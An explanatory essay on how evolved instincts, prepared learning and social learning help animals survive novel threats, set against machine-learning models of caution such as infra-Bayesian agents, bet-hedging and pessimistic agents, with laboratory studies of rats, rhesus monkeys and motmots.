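# How Evolved Instincts and Learning Help Animals Survive New Threats, and What Artificial Agents Could Take From Them

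## The claim that evolution prepares animals for the unknown

Animals often survive dangers they have never met. One possible explanation is that natural selection has left them with built-in wariness, a readiness to learn some dangers faster than others, and a memory that retains a single bad experience. Machine learning researchers are interested in how animals do this because their own systems can fail badly in situations that training did not cover.

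*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses mushrooms to illustrate the problem. Imagine a neural network, a program that learns its own rules from examples, that has learned to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then encounters a species that was in none of the examples but has a cap much like those of edible mushrooms. The network may well class it as food, because the boundary it has learned places every possible mushroom on either the edible or the deadly side. A sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone, because the species is new and a mistake could be fatal.

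This is only a thought experiment, but it shows that whether a mushroom is novel depends on what the forager has encountered before. Engineers have methods that estimate how unsure a network is, and these might flag an unfamiliar mushroom. But they don't determine what the network should do next. Refusing to act, which is a good response to a strange mushroom, is a poor one for a driver in fast traffic.

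### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

The "Knightian" in the paper's title refers to the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In his examples, a gambler faces risk because he can work out the odds of a fair die without throwing it. An insurer also faces risk, because it can count past fires even though it cannot deduce how many buildings in a town will burn. A manufacturer thinking of enlarging a factory faces uncertainty, because he can neither deduce the odds nor count past cases. As Knight puts it, the case is so nearly unique that there are too few others like it to tabulate.

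Lehman and colleagues take the idea further. They consider situations where some of the possible outcomes are unknown, so nobody can assign them probabilities. They ask how a caveman with no concept of a computer could have estimated the year in which people would invent the graphics processor. (The economist Milton Friedman rejected the whole distinction because he thought people can put a probability on anything.) They also argue that some ways of acting work better than others even when nobody can predict what will happen. An airliner that carries only enough fuel for its route is slightly cheaper to fly on a normal day, but spare fuel helps in many kinds of emergency that no planner listed.

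Knight was more cautious about this distinction than others who have used it. He thought the difference between measurable and unmeasurable cases was one of degree, and he wrote that it makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated decision, since a person acts on an estimate either way. The difference matters when many cases can be grouped together. Because selection acts over many cases, what is uncertain for one animal can be a measurable risk for its lineage. A mouse meeting its first owl has no record to consult, but its ancestors met owls over countless generations, and selection sorted the wary from the careless much as an insurer's tables sort buildings.

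*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) partly shows how a formal model can include this kind of uncertainty. "Infra-Bayesian" agents work with a set of candidate probabilities instead of settling on one. In one demonstration, the agent chooses between two levers, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. At every step, an unknown mechanism, possibly a hostile one, resets the chance of a reward to between 0.3 and 0.7 for lever 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for lever 2, so past rewards carry no usable information. The agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and chooses lever 2. It keeps choosing lever 2 even if lever 1 gives better rewards for a long stretch, because an adversary could be making lever 1 look attractive in order to reduce its rewards once the agent switches.

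So the model works without probabilities, but it still relies on a list of outcomes. The researchers supplied both the ranges and the two possible payments, and neither is available for an unknown mushroom.

### What reinforcement learning assumes

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards and penalties which actions to take. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a number (the reward) and enters a new state. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, which today is usually a neural network.

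Lehman and colleagues object to several assumptions that usually come with this picture. The most basic is that the world is fixed, so the agent will be used in the same situations it trained on. If it is used in different situations, which is called distribution shift, there is no mathematical guarantee that its network will behave sensibly.

The second assumption concerns the future. The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

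G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. With γ at 0.99, a catastrophe a thousand steps ahead counts for about 0.00004 of its size, so the agent is close to indifferent to it. Some methods drop the discount and maximise average reward instead, but these often assume that no failure is permanent, which is an awkward assumption to make about predators.

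Training also usually comes in separate episodes. A robot walks from start to goal, and then the world resets. If it can gain a second by straining its motors, it will do so, because the wear doesn't lower its score in any episode. The agent also normally maximises expected reward, the average over many runs. Two taxis that both take 40 minutes on average score the same, even if one varies by five minutes and the other by twenty. Such averages can hide rare disasters. A child can learn from touching a hot stove once, but a single disaster may have little effect on a learning algorithm when the same round of updates includes thousands of uneventful examples.

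Reinforcement learning researchers know this and have built variants that relax each assumption. Some methods handle noisy or partly hidden environments, some optimise performance in the worst case, and others, known as meta-learning, train an agent on a family of tasks so that it can pick up new ones quickly. The paper argues that every variant still requires the researcher to specify in advance how the world may differ. A meta-learning agent, for instance, can do perfectly well by identifying which familiar task it faces and running the solution it already has. Its training does not reward it for coping with a task from outside the family.

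I think this reply is fair as a description of the mathematics, but it establishes less about the systems.

A system can perform better than the theory behind it predicts, and Lehman and colleagues concede that large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, are useful in many open-ended situations. Some of their evidence that these models are fragile was also becoming outdated as they wrote. They cite ARC, a set of puzzles designed to require skills that training data barely support, as a test on which such models had done poorly until recently. A high score on such a test does not by itself show whether a model can handle novelty or was trained on enough similar puzzles.

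Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) had questioned the same foundations six months earlier in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They object that the field models environments in detail but has no agreed model of an agent, that it treats learning as a search for a solution after which learning can stop, and that it assumes a single reward number can express any goal. The second objection overlaps with the problem of assuming a fixed world, since an agent that has stopped learning cannot adapt when the world changes. The third is relevant to caution because a standard reward can represent a set of preferences only if they obey five axioms, one of which excludes some risk-sensitive goals. Abel and colleagues want to drop the first two habits and keep the third while recognizing its limits. Like Lehman's paper, theirs is a position paper and contains no experiment.

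### Four factors, and the step from lineages to animals

Evolution has no formal model of risk, and no foresight. Lehman and colleagues attribute the robustness of its products to four factors that work together:

1. Selection favours whatever persists, over spans of time with no fixed end.
2. Lineages keep diversifying, so that many different ways of making a living are on trial at once.
3. The adaptations of one species create new difficulties for others, which test them in ways that nothing in their past did.
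4. Mutation can alter any part of an organism, including the machinery with which it learns.

The paper compares each genome to a bet on how to survive an unknown future, with the losing bets disappearing. It calls this process "diversify-and-filter". The opposite is "anticipate-and-train", the usual practice in machine learning, in which engineers imagine what could go wrong, collect or simulate examples, and train the system on them. Testers then attack the system, engineers patch the holes, and the cycle repeats. The paper does not propose abandoning this practice, but argues that the list of imagined problems is always finite and that an adversary (an opponent who changes its behaviour to exploit the agent's weaknesses) will look for whatever is not on it.

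A long record of survival shows that a lineage coped with past dangers or was lucky, but it is weaker evidence that the lineage will survive the next danger. Every living species descends from an unbroken line of survivors, as did the trilobites, which died out after more than 200 million years.

A second gap matters more for what artificial agents might borrow. The four factors explain how life as a whole, or a large and varied population, survives a shock, but not how an individual animal does. A single mouse cannot diversify and filter, so any preparation evolution has given it must be in its body and brain. That preparation can include priors. In statistics, a prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data. An evolved prior is an expectation, or a bias in learning, that an animal inherits because it helped its ancestors survive. For example, toads try to eat small moving things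 and avoid large ones. Because this rule is crude, it also covers large animals that no toad has ever seen. Fear responses in mammals are quick, often triggered by simple visual features, and err towards false alarms, because fleeing needlessly is far less harmful than missing a predator.

The comparison with machines depends most on a short passage in Lehman and colleagues. They write that surprise, caution and fear can help an animal recognise a new situation and hold back, and that robust episodic memory (the memory of particular events) helps it generalise from a single example. They cite no study there for either claim. They add that animals' learning systems contain "rich priors" about the dangers each kind of animal faces, whereas researchers design reinforcement learning algorithms to work on any task and so build in very little about particular dangers. When such an algorithm has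 a systematic flaw, a person has to find it. For example, Deep Q-learning, a widely used method, overestimated the value of its possible actions, and researchers corrected it by hand.

The paper explicitly says that its argument is not an endorsement of evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed and mutate candidate solutions. Most such programs search for one best solution in a fixed environment, and their populations soon converge on near-copies of each other, so they lack the diversity that the argument relies on. Its authors have more hope for artificial life, the simulation of whole worlds of competing creatures, but they know of no work that has tested whether those worlds produce robustness to the unknown.

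### Three claims that can come apart

The argument runs together three claims that need different evidence:

- Robustness: animals cope well with novel threats, meaning dangers that the individual has not met before.
- Cause: evolved priors and learning mechanisms are the reason they cope.
- Transfer: building counterparts of those mechanisms into machines would make the machines more robust.

The robustness claim could be true even if the causal one is false. For example, a population might survive a new predator because it breeds quickly, even if no individual responds well to the threat. The transfer claim could be false even if the other two are true. This could happen if fear helps only when present dangers resemble those that shaped it, and a software agent's dangers are unlike any that animals' ancestors faced. The transfer claim could also be true even if the other two are false,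 since a mechanism borrowed from a mistaken theory of animals may still improve a machine.

Lehman and colleagues treat the claim of robustness as the most secure. Their examples include invasive species that thrive far from home and people who drive in a foreign country without retraining. But *Novel predators emit novel cues* reports that introduced predators have twice the impact of native ones on native prey, and biologists suspect that the prey often fail to recognise the introduced predators. Whether animals look robust depends heavily on which animals one picks and how new the threat is.

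### Three grades of novelty

A threat can be new to an individual animal but old to its lineage. Mice have a generalised fear of open spaces, where they are easy to catch, and a mouse can show this fear without ever having met a predator there. This is good evidence of an evolved prior, but no evidence that evolution prepares animals for the unknown, because the mouse's ancestors faced the same danger.

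A new threat can also resemble an old one. Bandicoots are small Australian marsupials, and those on the mainland have long lived alongside dingoes. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* finds that mainland bandicoots avoid domestic dogs, which are close relatives of the dingo. Their defence against dingoes seems to extend to dogs.

The hardest grade is a threat that is new in kind to the lineage as well. Island bandicoots, which lack the mainland animals' history with dingoes, do not avoid dogs. Biologists call this failure prey naivety, and *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* attributes it to either a lack of exposure to the predator or a lack of shared evolutionary history with it. Only threats of this grade come close to Knightian uncertainty for the lineage, so the strong form of the robustness claim depends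 on how well animals handle them.

The grades also help with the problem of how to measure robustness to something that cannot be anticipated, which Lehman and colleagues raise against their own argument. A test only needs a threat that is new to the animal, such as a dog for an island bandicoot, even if the experimenter is familiar with it. This test is harder to arrange for a language model, because its training text may well describe whatever danger the experimenter has in mind.

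Real cases can be hard to sort into grades. Some Pacific island skinks respond to the smell of Pacific rats, with which they have lived for thousands of years, but not to the smell of ship rats, which belong to the same genus. The two rats are plainly similar to a zoologist, but apparently not to a skink going by smell. Resemblance therefore has to be judged by the cues the animal uses, preferably before the experiment. Otherwise, every failure can be explained afterwards by calling the threat new in kind. Grades also change over generations, as a predator that was new in kind becomes a familiar one. *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?* reports a native mammal that recognises a predator people introduced long ago, and argues that prey which do not die out will eventually learn or adapt.

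## Mathematical models of when caution pays

The simplest model of when caution is worthwhile compares the loss from fleeing with the average loss from staying put. Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. If it flees, it loses 1 unit of energy and feeding time, whether or not an owl is there. Being caught is a loss of 100 units. If p is the probability that an owl made the noise, a mouse that stays put loses 100p units on average. So the mouse does better to flee whenever 100p is greater than 1, that is, when the chance of an owl exceeds 1 in 100.

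Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the general rule: flee whenever

p > C_R / C_D,

where C_R is the cost of the response and C_D is the cost of not responding when the danger is real. In his example, fleeing from a lion costs 100 calories and an attack costs 10,000, so the threshold is again 1 in 100. The principle takes its name from household smoke detectors, whose false alarms are a minor annoyance compared with an undetected fire. Nesse uses it to explain panic attacks, coughing and vomiting, which the body often produces when nothing is wrong.

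Nesse writes that 99% of the responses in the lion example will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also flees from noises that are more likely to come from a lion, which lowers the share of false alarms. If half of the noises it flees from have a 1% chance of coming from a lion and the other half have a 21% chance, 89% of its flights are unnecessary. The policy can still be right when most alarms are false.

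The rule assumes that fleeing gives complete protection. If fleeing works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 1 in 50. Nesse also notes that better information reduces false alarms without making the animal less safe, so a jumpy animal may just see or hear poorly.

The difficulty with a novel threat is estimating p, the probability that it is dangerous. A low threshold for fleeing helps only if something about the new predator raises the animal's estimate. An alarm response to anything large and fast will cover many predators that the lineage has never met. But if an island bandicoot doesn't recognize anything about a dog as dangerous, it will stay put however low its threshold is.

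### Cautious action without distorted belief

Psychologists have built a broader theory, called error management theory, on the same asymmetry. It holds that where one kind of mistake was consistently worse for our ancestors than another, evolution should have left us biased towards the less serious one. Johnson (2013) argues that the same approach could improve modern decisions, such as how strong an earthquake a nuclear plant should be able to withstand.

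McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that the theory confuses biased behaviour with biased belief. Behaviour is biased if it produces one type of error more often than the other, whereas beliefs are biased if they depart systematically from what the evidence supports. In their example, a film star will approach a woman in a bar if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she will welcome it. He correctly believes that 2% of women would, so he approaches every woman he meets, and 98% slap him. He looks deluded even though his beliefs are accurate. Similarly, a mouse that flees whenever the chance of an owl is at least 1% will flee from every rustle if it correctly puts that chance at 2%.

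Their model also shows that even a modest difference between the losses from two errors can make an animal look very cautious. Let z be the loss from the worse error divided by the loss from the milder one. For an agent that reliably picks the better option, the weakest belief that justifies caution is 1/(1 + z). The mouse loses 1 by fleeing unnecessarily and 99 by failing to flee (100 for capture, minus the 1 it saved by staying), so z is 99 and the threshold is again 1 in 100. When the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% when z is 9, and a further tenfold increase in z lowers it by only about nine more percentage points.

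This makes it hard to infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour. A mouse that seems to flee too readily might be overestimating the chance of an owl, overestimating the harm, or wrongly treating a harmless setting as one where failing to flee is worse than fleeing needlessly. It might also be making no mistake. McKay and Efferson conclude that a distorted belief can be an adaptation only if something prevents accurate beliefs, for example if the necessary brain circuitry would use too many resources. Otherwise, the animal would do better to judge the danger accurately and act early.

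Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, modelled people who decide one after another, each using private evidence and the choices of those before them. Small differences in the costs of errors had a large effect on choices. A built-in tendency to misread evidence as a sign of danger could distort beliefs, but unless the tendency was strong, beliefs often still moved towards the truth. They also ran an experiment with a cue meant to activate "hyperactive agency detection", a hypothesised readiness to see a living agent behind ambiguous events. The cue had no detectable effect on choices. This null result doesn't rule out other biases, but it supports their view that unequal error costs can explain a lot of caution without distorted beliefs.

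To make a robot cautious, a designer could either make it overestimate danger or leave its estimates alone and raise the penalty for the worse error. The second approach seems better when the robot also uses those estimates for other purposes.

### Bet-hedging

The alarm threshold minimises average loss, which can be the wrong quantity to optimise for a lineage because reproduction multiplies from one generation to the next.

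Suppose a hypothetical animal breeds once, dies within the year, and comes in two types. Type A leaves 3 offspring in a good year and none in a bad one, and on average one year in ten is bad. Type B leaves an average of 1.5 offspring per individual every year. A's average is 2.7, well above B's. After ten good years in a row, each original A would have 59,049 descendants and each original B about 58. But the first bad year wipes out type A. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and its chance of lasting fifty is about 1 in 200.

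The usual measure of long-run growth is therefore the geometric mean, which over n years is the nth root of the product of the yearly growth rates. A single zero makes the product zero, so A's geometric mean is 0, while B's is 1.5.

Now suppose that one genotype produces both types among its offspring:

| Offspring produced | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
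|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| All B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half A, half B | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 2.02 |
| 80% A, 20% B | 2.7 | 0.3 | 2.46 | 2.17 |

The mixture of A and B has a lower ordinary average than pure A but grows faster than either pure type in the long run. The best mixture is 80% A. Mixing works only because one genotype produces both types. If A and B each bred true, the first bad year would leave only B.

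*Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) defines bet-hedging strictly, as a strategy that raises the geometric mean at the expense of the ordinary average. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual plays safe, as with type B. In diversifying bet-hedging, the genotype spreads its offspring across different types. The paper contrasts both with insurance, which improves the ordinary average. For example, a small bird in winter carries extra fat when the weather is changeable, because being slightly too heavy is less harmful than starving overnight. Under this definition, a mouse that flees at a 1% chance of an owl is using insurance, because that policy gives it the best average result. In the paper's model, conservative bet-hedging shifts behaviour further towards safety than insurance alone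 does.

Selection also favours more caution when individuals share their bad luck. In the example, a bad year strikes every A at once. If each A instead had its own independent 1-in-10 chance of leaving no offspring, a large population would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every year and far outgrow B. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, describe a three-way trade-off between means, variances and correlations. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, found in simulations that strategies with more variable payoffs evolve where individuals' fortunes are less correlated. A thousand robots running the same policy would be more like type A in the example, because a situation that defeats one could defeat them all.

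The geometric mean does not exactly measure survival, though. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations of whole individuals, which can die out by chance. In one case, a parent divides its offspring between a rich habitat with occasional catastrophes and a poorer but stable one. The geometric mean is highest with about 85% of offspring in the rich habitat, and the simulations also favoured spreading offspring across both.

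The result was different in their other case, which compared a strategy suited to good years, one suited to bad years and an even mixture of the two. The mixture had the highest geometric mean and survived best for about 30 generations, but after about 40 the bad-year specialist was ahead. All three populations were shrinking, and a population in steady decline is sure to die out, whereas one with variable growth may get a lucky run. The differences were tiny, and Okabe and his co-authors needed a million simulated runs to confirm them. They still regard the geometric mean as a useful guideline, but the best strategy can depend on how many generations are considered.

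### When to inherit a response and when to learn it

A lineage that needs caution can either carry it in the genes or leave each animal to acquire it. In 1991 the biologist David Stephens proposed a rule based on two kinds of stability. If a cue signals the same danger from one generation to the next, an inherited response works and saves the animal the cost of learning. If the meaning of the cue changes between generations but stays the same within a lifetime, learning pays, because what the animal finds out early remains true. If the meaning also keeps changing within a lifetime, the animal gains little by learning, since each lesson soon goes out of date. (Biologists have since tested the rule on fruit flies.)

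Danger complicates this, because an animal may die the first time it meets a threat. If a snake kills half the animals that approach it, half of those that try to learn about snakes by approaching one will die. Animals can avoid that risk by watching what happens to others, so a model of danger needs to include social learning as well.

Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated a population of 100 agents. At every step, each agent chooses among ten options, which could represent foods or feeding sites. Each option gives a reward between 0 and 20, and up to seven are dangerous, with a 50% chance of killing an agent each time it chooses one. A dangerous option can also give a high reward, so an agent may learn to prefer it before dying from it.

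After each choice, an agent moves its estimate of the option's value 30% of the way towards the reward it has just received. It also inherits ten numbers, one for each option, that make the options more or less attractive from birth. These are evolved priors, which the paper calls preparedness. The chance of choosing option i is proportional to

e^(Qᵢ + Pᵢ),

where Qᵢ is the learned value and Pᵢ is the inherited one. Two further genes control social learning. One allows an agent to learn from the outcome of another agent's choice, including its death, and the other passes a parent's learned values to its offspring. Survivors that have gathered more reward are more likely to reproduce and fill the places of the dead, and occasional mutations alter the genes. Each simulation ran for 50,000 steps.

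Preparedness and social learning both evolved. Populations with preparedness gathered less food because their agents stuck to a few options even when rewards elsewhere had improved, but far fewer agents died from dangerous choices. Where rewards changed over time, agents with both social learning genes tended to take over the population, and preparedness evolved alongside them.

When parents were the sole source of social learning, they taught only what had gone well, because an agent that chose a fatal option died and could not pass on the lesson. Agents that also watched others could learn which options were deadly and teach this to their offspring.

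Inherited attraction to the safe options rose almost in proportion to the number of dangerous ones. Surprisingly, inherited aversion stayed about the same, even in worlds with no danger. Attraction and aversion are partly interchangeable in this model because only the differences between options affect choice. Even so, the result suggests that an engineer looking for a counterpart to animal fear might also consider a built-in preference for options known to be safe.

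In the simulation most relevant to novel threats, there was a 1-in-1,000 chance at each step that a safe option would become the dangerous one and the old danger would become safe. Agents with both kinds of social learning dominated here too, but preparedness contributed little. An agent lived for about 50 steps if nothing killed it early, so a danger typically lasted for around 20 lifetimes, which was apparently too short a time for the genes to adapt.

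These simulations put evolved priors at a disadvantage because each inherited number applies to only one option. An agent can't inherit a general wariness of large animals, for example, which would carry over to a new predator. The simulations also favor social learning, which carries no penalty and never goes wrong. Lindström and colleagues call this a best-case scenario for social learning. Only one option was dangerous at a time, because populations collapsed when there were more. The "new" danger was new to the agents' experience, but it was always one of the ten options that every agent already had.

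### Exploration and worst cases in artificial agents

An artificial agent that learns by trial and error has the same problem as an animal that can only learn whether a snake is dangerous by testing it. The agent can't find out whether an action is the best one without trying it. Theorists have therefore looked for "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose choices eventually become about as good as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start.

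Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved that if this guarantee has to hold in every environment that a computer could simulate, an agent that has it will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. Roughly, the argument is that whatever the agent has seen, some possible environment fits it and offers a huge reward for an action the agent has been avoiding. To keep its guarantee in that environment, the agent must eventually try the action. The same applies to every action it has avoided, including the fatal ones, so it will sooner or later do something fatal unless it has already lost the ability to. The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a position where it can count on near-maximal reward forever, because from there it could safely stop exploring.

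The theorem shows that an agent can't be sure of both eventually behaving optimally in every possible world and avoiding every fatal experiment. It doesn't predict that animals or machines in practical use will destroy themselves, because none of them is guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in every possible world.

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter responded with a pessimistic agent that has a mentor. The agent keeps a set of models of how the world might work and chooses the policy with the best expected reward in the worst of them. A larger set makes it more pessimistic. Because a pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, it can hand a decision to the mentor, which may be a person or a program known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. They also proved that the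 agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while deferring to it less and less often.

This design comes closer than the other models to formalising the decision to leave the strange mushroom alone, and nobody needs to list the forbidden events in advance. But the proof assumes that the agent's models include the true world, along with worlds where an unprecedented event turns out badly. The agent also relies on the mentor to learn what is safe, and a young animal facing a predator new to its lineage has no such mentor. The design is idealised, and engineers have had to use much simpler methods to build agents that ask for help.

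*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports programs that work in very small worlds. In its two-lever demonstration, the infra-Bayesian agent could choose a lever without a prior over the permitted reward probabilities, while a conventional agent needed one. The paper acknowledges that a conventional agent would have pulled the same lever if it had used a uniform prior, which treats all those probabilities as equally likely.

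A later experiment in the paper shows the benefits and drawbacks of worst-case choice more clearly. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to discover which is which. In a safe world, neither lever does any harm. In a risky world, each pull of the lever that rewards more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which lever is better, but it assigns no probability to its world being risky and prepares for the worse case. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that start with a definite probability that the world is risky.

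When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability of 99% did exactly as well. A Bayesian agent that started with a probability of 1% suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. Median regret, the shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true world, was 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 609.6 for the misinformed Bayesian one.

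When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent, which had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs. The median doesn't reflect these rare disasters, but the Bayesian agent still does better on average when they are included. It loses roughly 600 in a risky world, and since only 1 world in 100 is risky, this adds about 6 to its average regret. Worst-case choice therefore helped when the agent's assumptions about danger were badly wrong, but led to much higher regret when danger really was rare.

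### Where the numbers come from

All of these models show which behaviour would do best if certain facts held, and someone has to supply those facts, either as losses or as a set of possible worlds. The models don't show that real animals behave that way for that reason.

In the bet-hedging example, the best mixture was 80% A because only one year in ten was bad. If the climate shifts so that every second year is bad, the same mixture multiplies by 2.7 in good years and 0.3 in bad ones, a geometric mean of 0.9, and the lineage dies out. Pure B, which looked overcautious before, still grows by a factor of 1.5 every year. Selection can tune a lineage to the odds of dangers it has met many times, but not to the odds of a new kind of danger.

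Worst-case methods use a list of possible worlds instead of probabilities. The agent has no protection from a danger that the list leaves out. But if the list includes every disaster anyone can imagine, every action has a terrible worst case, and the agent has no basis for choosing one.

In a 1976 passage that Lehman and colleagues quote, Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction and wrote that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". We can treat a mouse the same way, even though it does no arithmetic. An observer who knows how much the mouse loses by fleeing and by being caught can work out the odds implied by the noises it flees from.

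Lehman and colleagues borrow part of their reply from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who point out that nobody could have stated the probability of the wheel being invented before it existed, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it. Lehman and colleagues add that under Friedman's assumption, people are in effect to blame for failing to foresee everything that could happen, and that in machine learning the blame often shifts to the researcher who designed the training environment.

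Friedman's position works better as a description of choices than as advice on how to make them. An observer can often find probabilities that fit what an animal or a machine does, but those probabilities may be useless for predicting what will happen next. The misinformed Bayesian agent assigned a probability to every outcome and still met catastrophe in 65% of its runs. This doesn't show that agents should do without probabilities, because the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap only after the researchers had told it there might be one.

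## Laboratory experiments on animals meeting new dangers

A model can show that inherited caution would be useful, but not that any animal has it. To test for it, experimenters need animals whose history they know. A wild monkey that runs from a snake may have inherited its fear, or it may have learned it from surviving a bite or watching its mother run. A monkey raised indoors that has never seen a snake allows a much cleaner test.

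Most of the classic experiments test for prepared learning, in which an animal learns some associations faster than others because of an evolved prior. A few test for a complete response that needs no learning.

### Rats that blame their food

*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) showed that rats connect some signals more readily with illness and others more readily with shock. Psychologists had assumed that an animal could learn to connect any signal with any outcome about equally well. In the experiment, rats licked sweetened water from a spout, and the licking set off a light and a noise. The researchers made some of the rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. They then tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had fallen ill avoided sweet water but not "bright,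 noisy" water, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

Each signal worked with only one outcome, so differences in how noticeable the signals were or how strong the punishments were can't alone explain the result. If the taste had been easier to notice than the light and noise, both groups should have learned to avoid it, and if illness had been a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats should have avoided both signals.

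Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, so the team repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as the two signals. The rats learned to avoid a pellet size after shock and a taste after illness. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a retrospective by a researcher whose laboratory did much of the follow-up work, the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. One concern with any such design is that illness might make a rat wary of all strong tastes, including those unrelated to the illness.

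The experiment is better evidence that rats have this bias than that they inherit it, because an adult rat has eaten many meals and could in principle have learned from them that stomach trouble tends to follow food.

### Monkeys that learned from edited videos

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, controlled their animals' past experience much more tightly by using laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen a snake, a flower, a crocodile or a rabbit. The same research group had already found that most such monkeys that did not initially fear snakes soon came to fear them after watching another monkey panic at one. Cook and Mineka wanted to know whether a monkey would learn to fear anything that seemed to frighten another monkey.

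Because monkeys do not panic at flowers, the researchers filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then replaced the snakes on the tape with other objects. In one version, the monkey on screen seemed to panic at a smaller toy snake. In another, it seemed to react with exactly the same panic to silk flowers.

In the first experiment, 22 monkeys watched either the snake tapes or the flower tapes in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. To test a monkey, the experimenters put food on a ledge behind an open box, so that the monkey had to reach over whatever was in the box. They timed the reach, up to 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing or clutching the cage. Before watching the tapes, both groups reached quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake tapes hesitated and showed distress at toy snakes, while the others still reached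 quickly over the flowers.

The second experiment used 20 monkeys, a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Every tape showed a monkey panicking at one toy and staying calm near the other. Monkeys that saw panic at the crocodile learned to fear it. Those that saw panic at the rabbit learned to fear neither toy, although they had watched the same panic and seen the crocodile just as often. So the monkeys had to see the panic and the crocodile together to learn the fear, and watching a frightened monkey was not enough by itself.

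In a related experiment, monkeys learned at fairly similar rates whether filmed flowers or filmed toy snakes signalled a reward. This suggests that monkeys do pay attention to flowers but have difficulty connecting them with fear.

It is less clear what the monkeys were responding to. The toys did not move, smell or feel slimy, which rules out several of the reasons people give for their disgust at snakes. Cook and Mineka also concede that there is little direct evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on rhesus monkeys, and the monkeys' fear may have spread from snakes to similar-looking animals. They suggest testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, which should lack the bias if predation produced it.

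These monkeys seem to inherit a readiness to acquire a fear of snakes when they see another monkey panic. A young monkey can therefore learn the fear without being bitten. This resembles the combination of preparedness and social learning that evolved in the simulations by Lindström and colleagues. However, it depends on a companion that already knows the danger, so monkeys can't learn from their troop to fear a predator that none of its members recognises.

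### Motmots that avoid coral snakes without experience

The turquoise-browed motmot lives in dry forests from Mexico to Costa Rica, where it eats lizards and probably small snakes. It shares its range with coral snakes, whose venom can kill a small bird within minutes.

Smith (1975), in *Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator*, took nine motmot chicks from four nests when they were 6 to 20 days old and raised them by hand. Motmots nest in burrows, so the chicks could not have seen a coral snake. Once they were old enough to catch prey, Smith put painted wooden rods about 8 cm long in their cages for five minutes at a time and counted the pecks. Some rods were patterned along their whole length, and others only on the third at one end.

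| Pattern | Pecks at fully painted rod | Partly painted rod: share of pecks at patterned end | Partly painted rod: share of pecks at opposite end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow with red rings | 0 | 15% | 80% |
| Yellow with red stripes | 60 | 47% | 38% |
| Green with blue rings | 89 | 67% | 33% |

When the birds first saw the rod covered in red and yellow rings, they flew to the far corner of the cage, and many gave alarm calls. They did not avoid rings in other colours, or red and yellow stripes painted lengthwise in the same proportions. Smith thought it unlikely that the birds were avoiding a wasp pattern, because adult motmots eat wasps and their relatives without apparent difficulty.

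The sample was small, and each brood shared a cage, so one frightened bird could have alarmed its siblings. But the difference between no pecks and 60 or 89 is large, and this is still much more direct evidence of an inherited response than the rat experiment.

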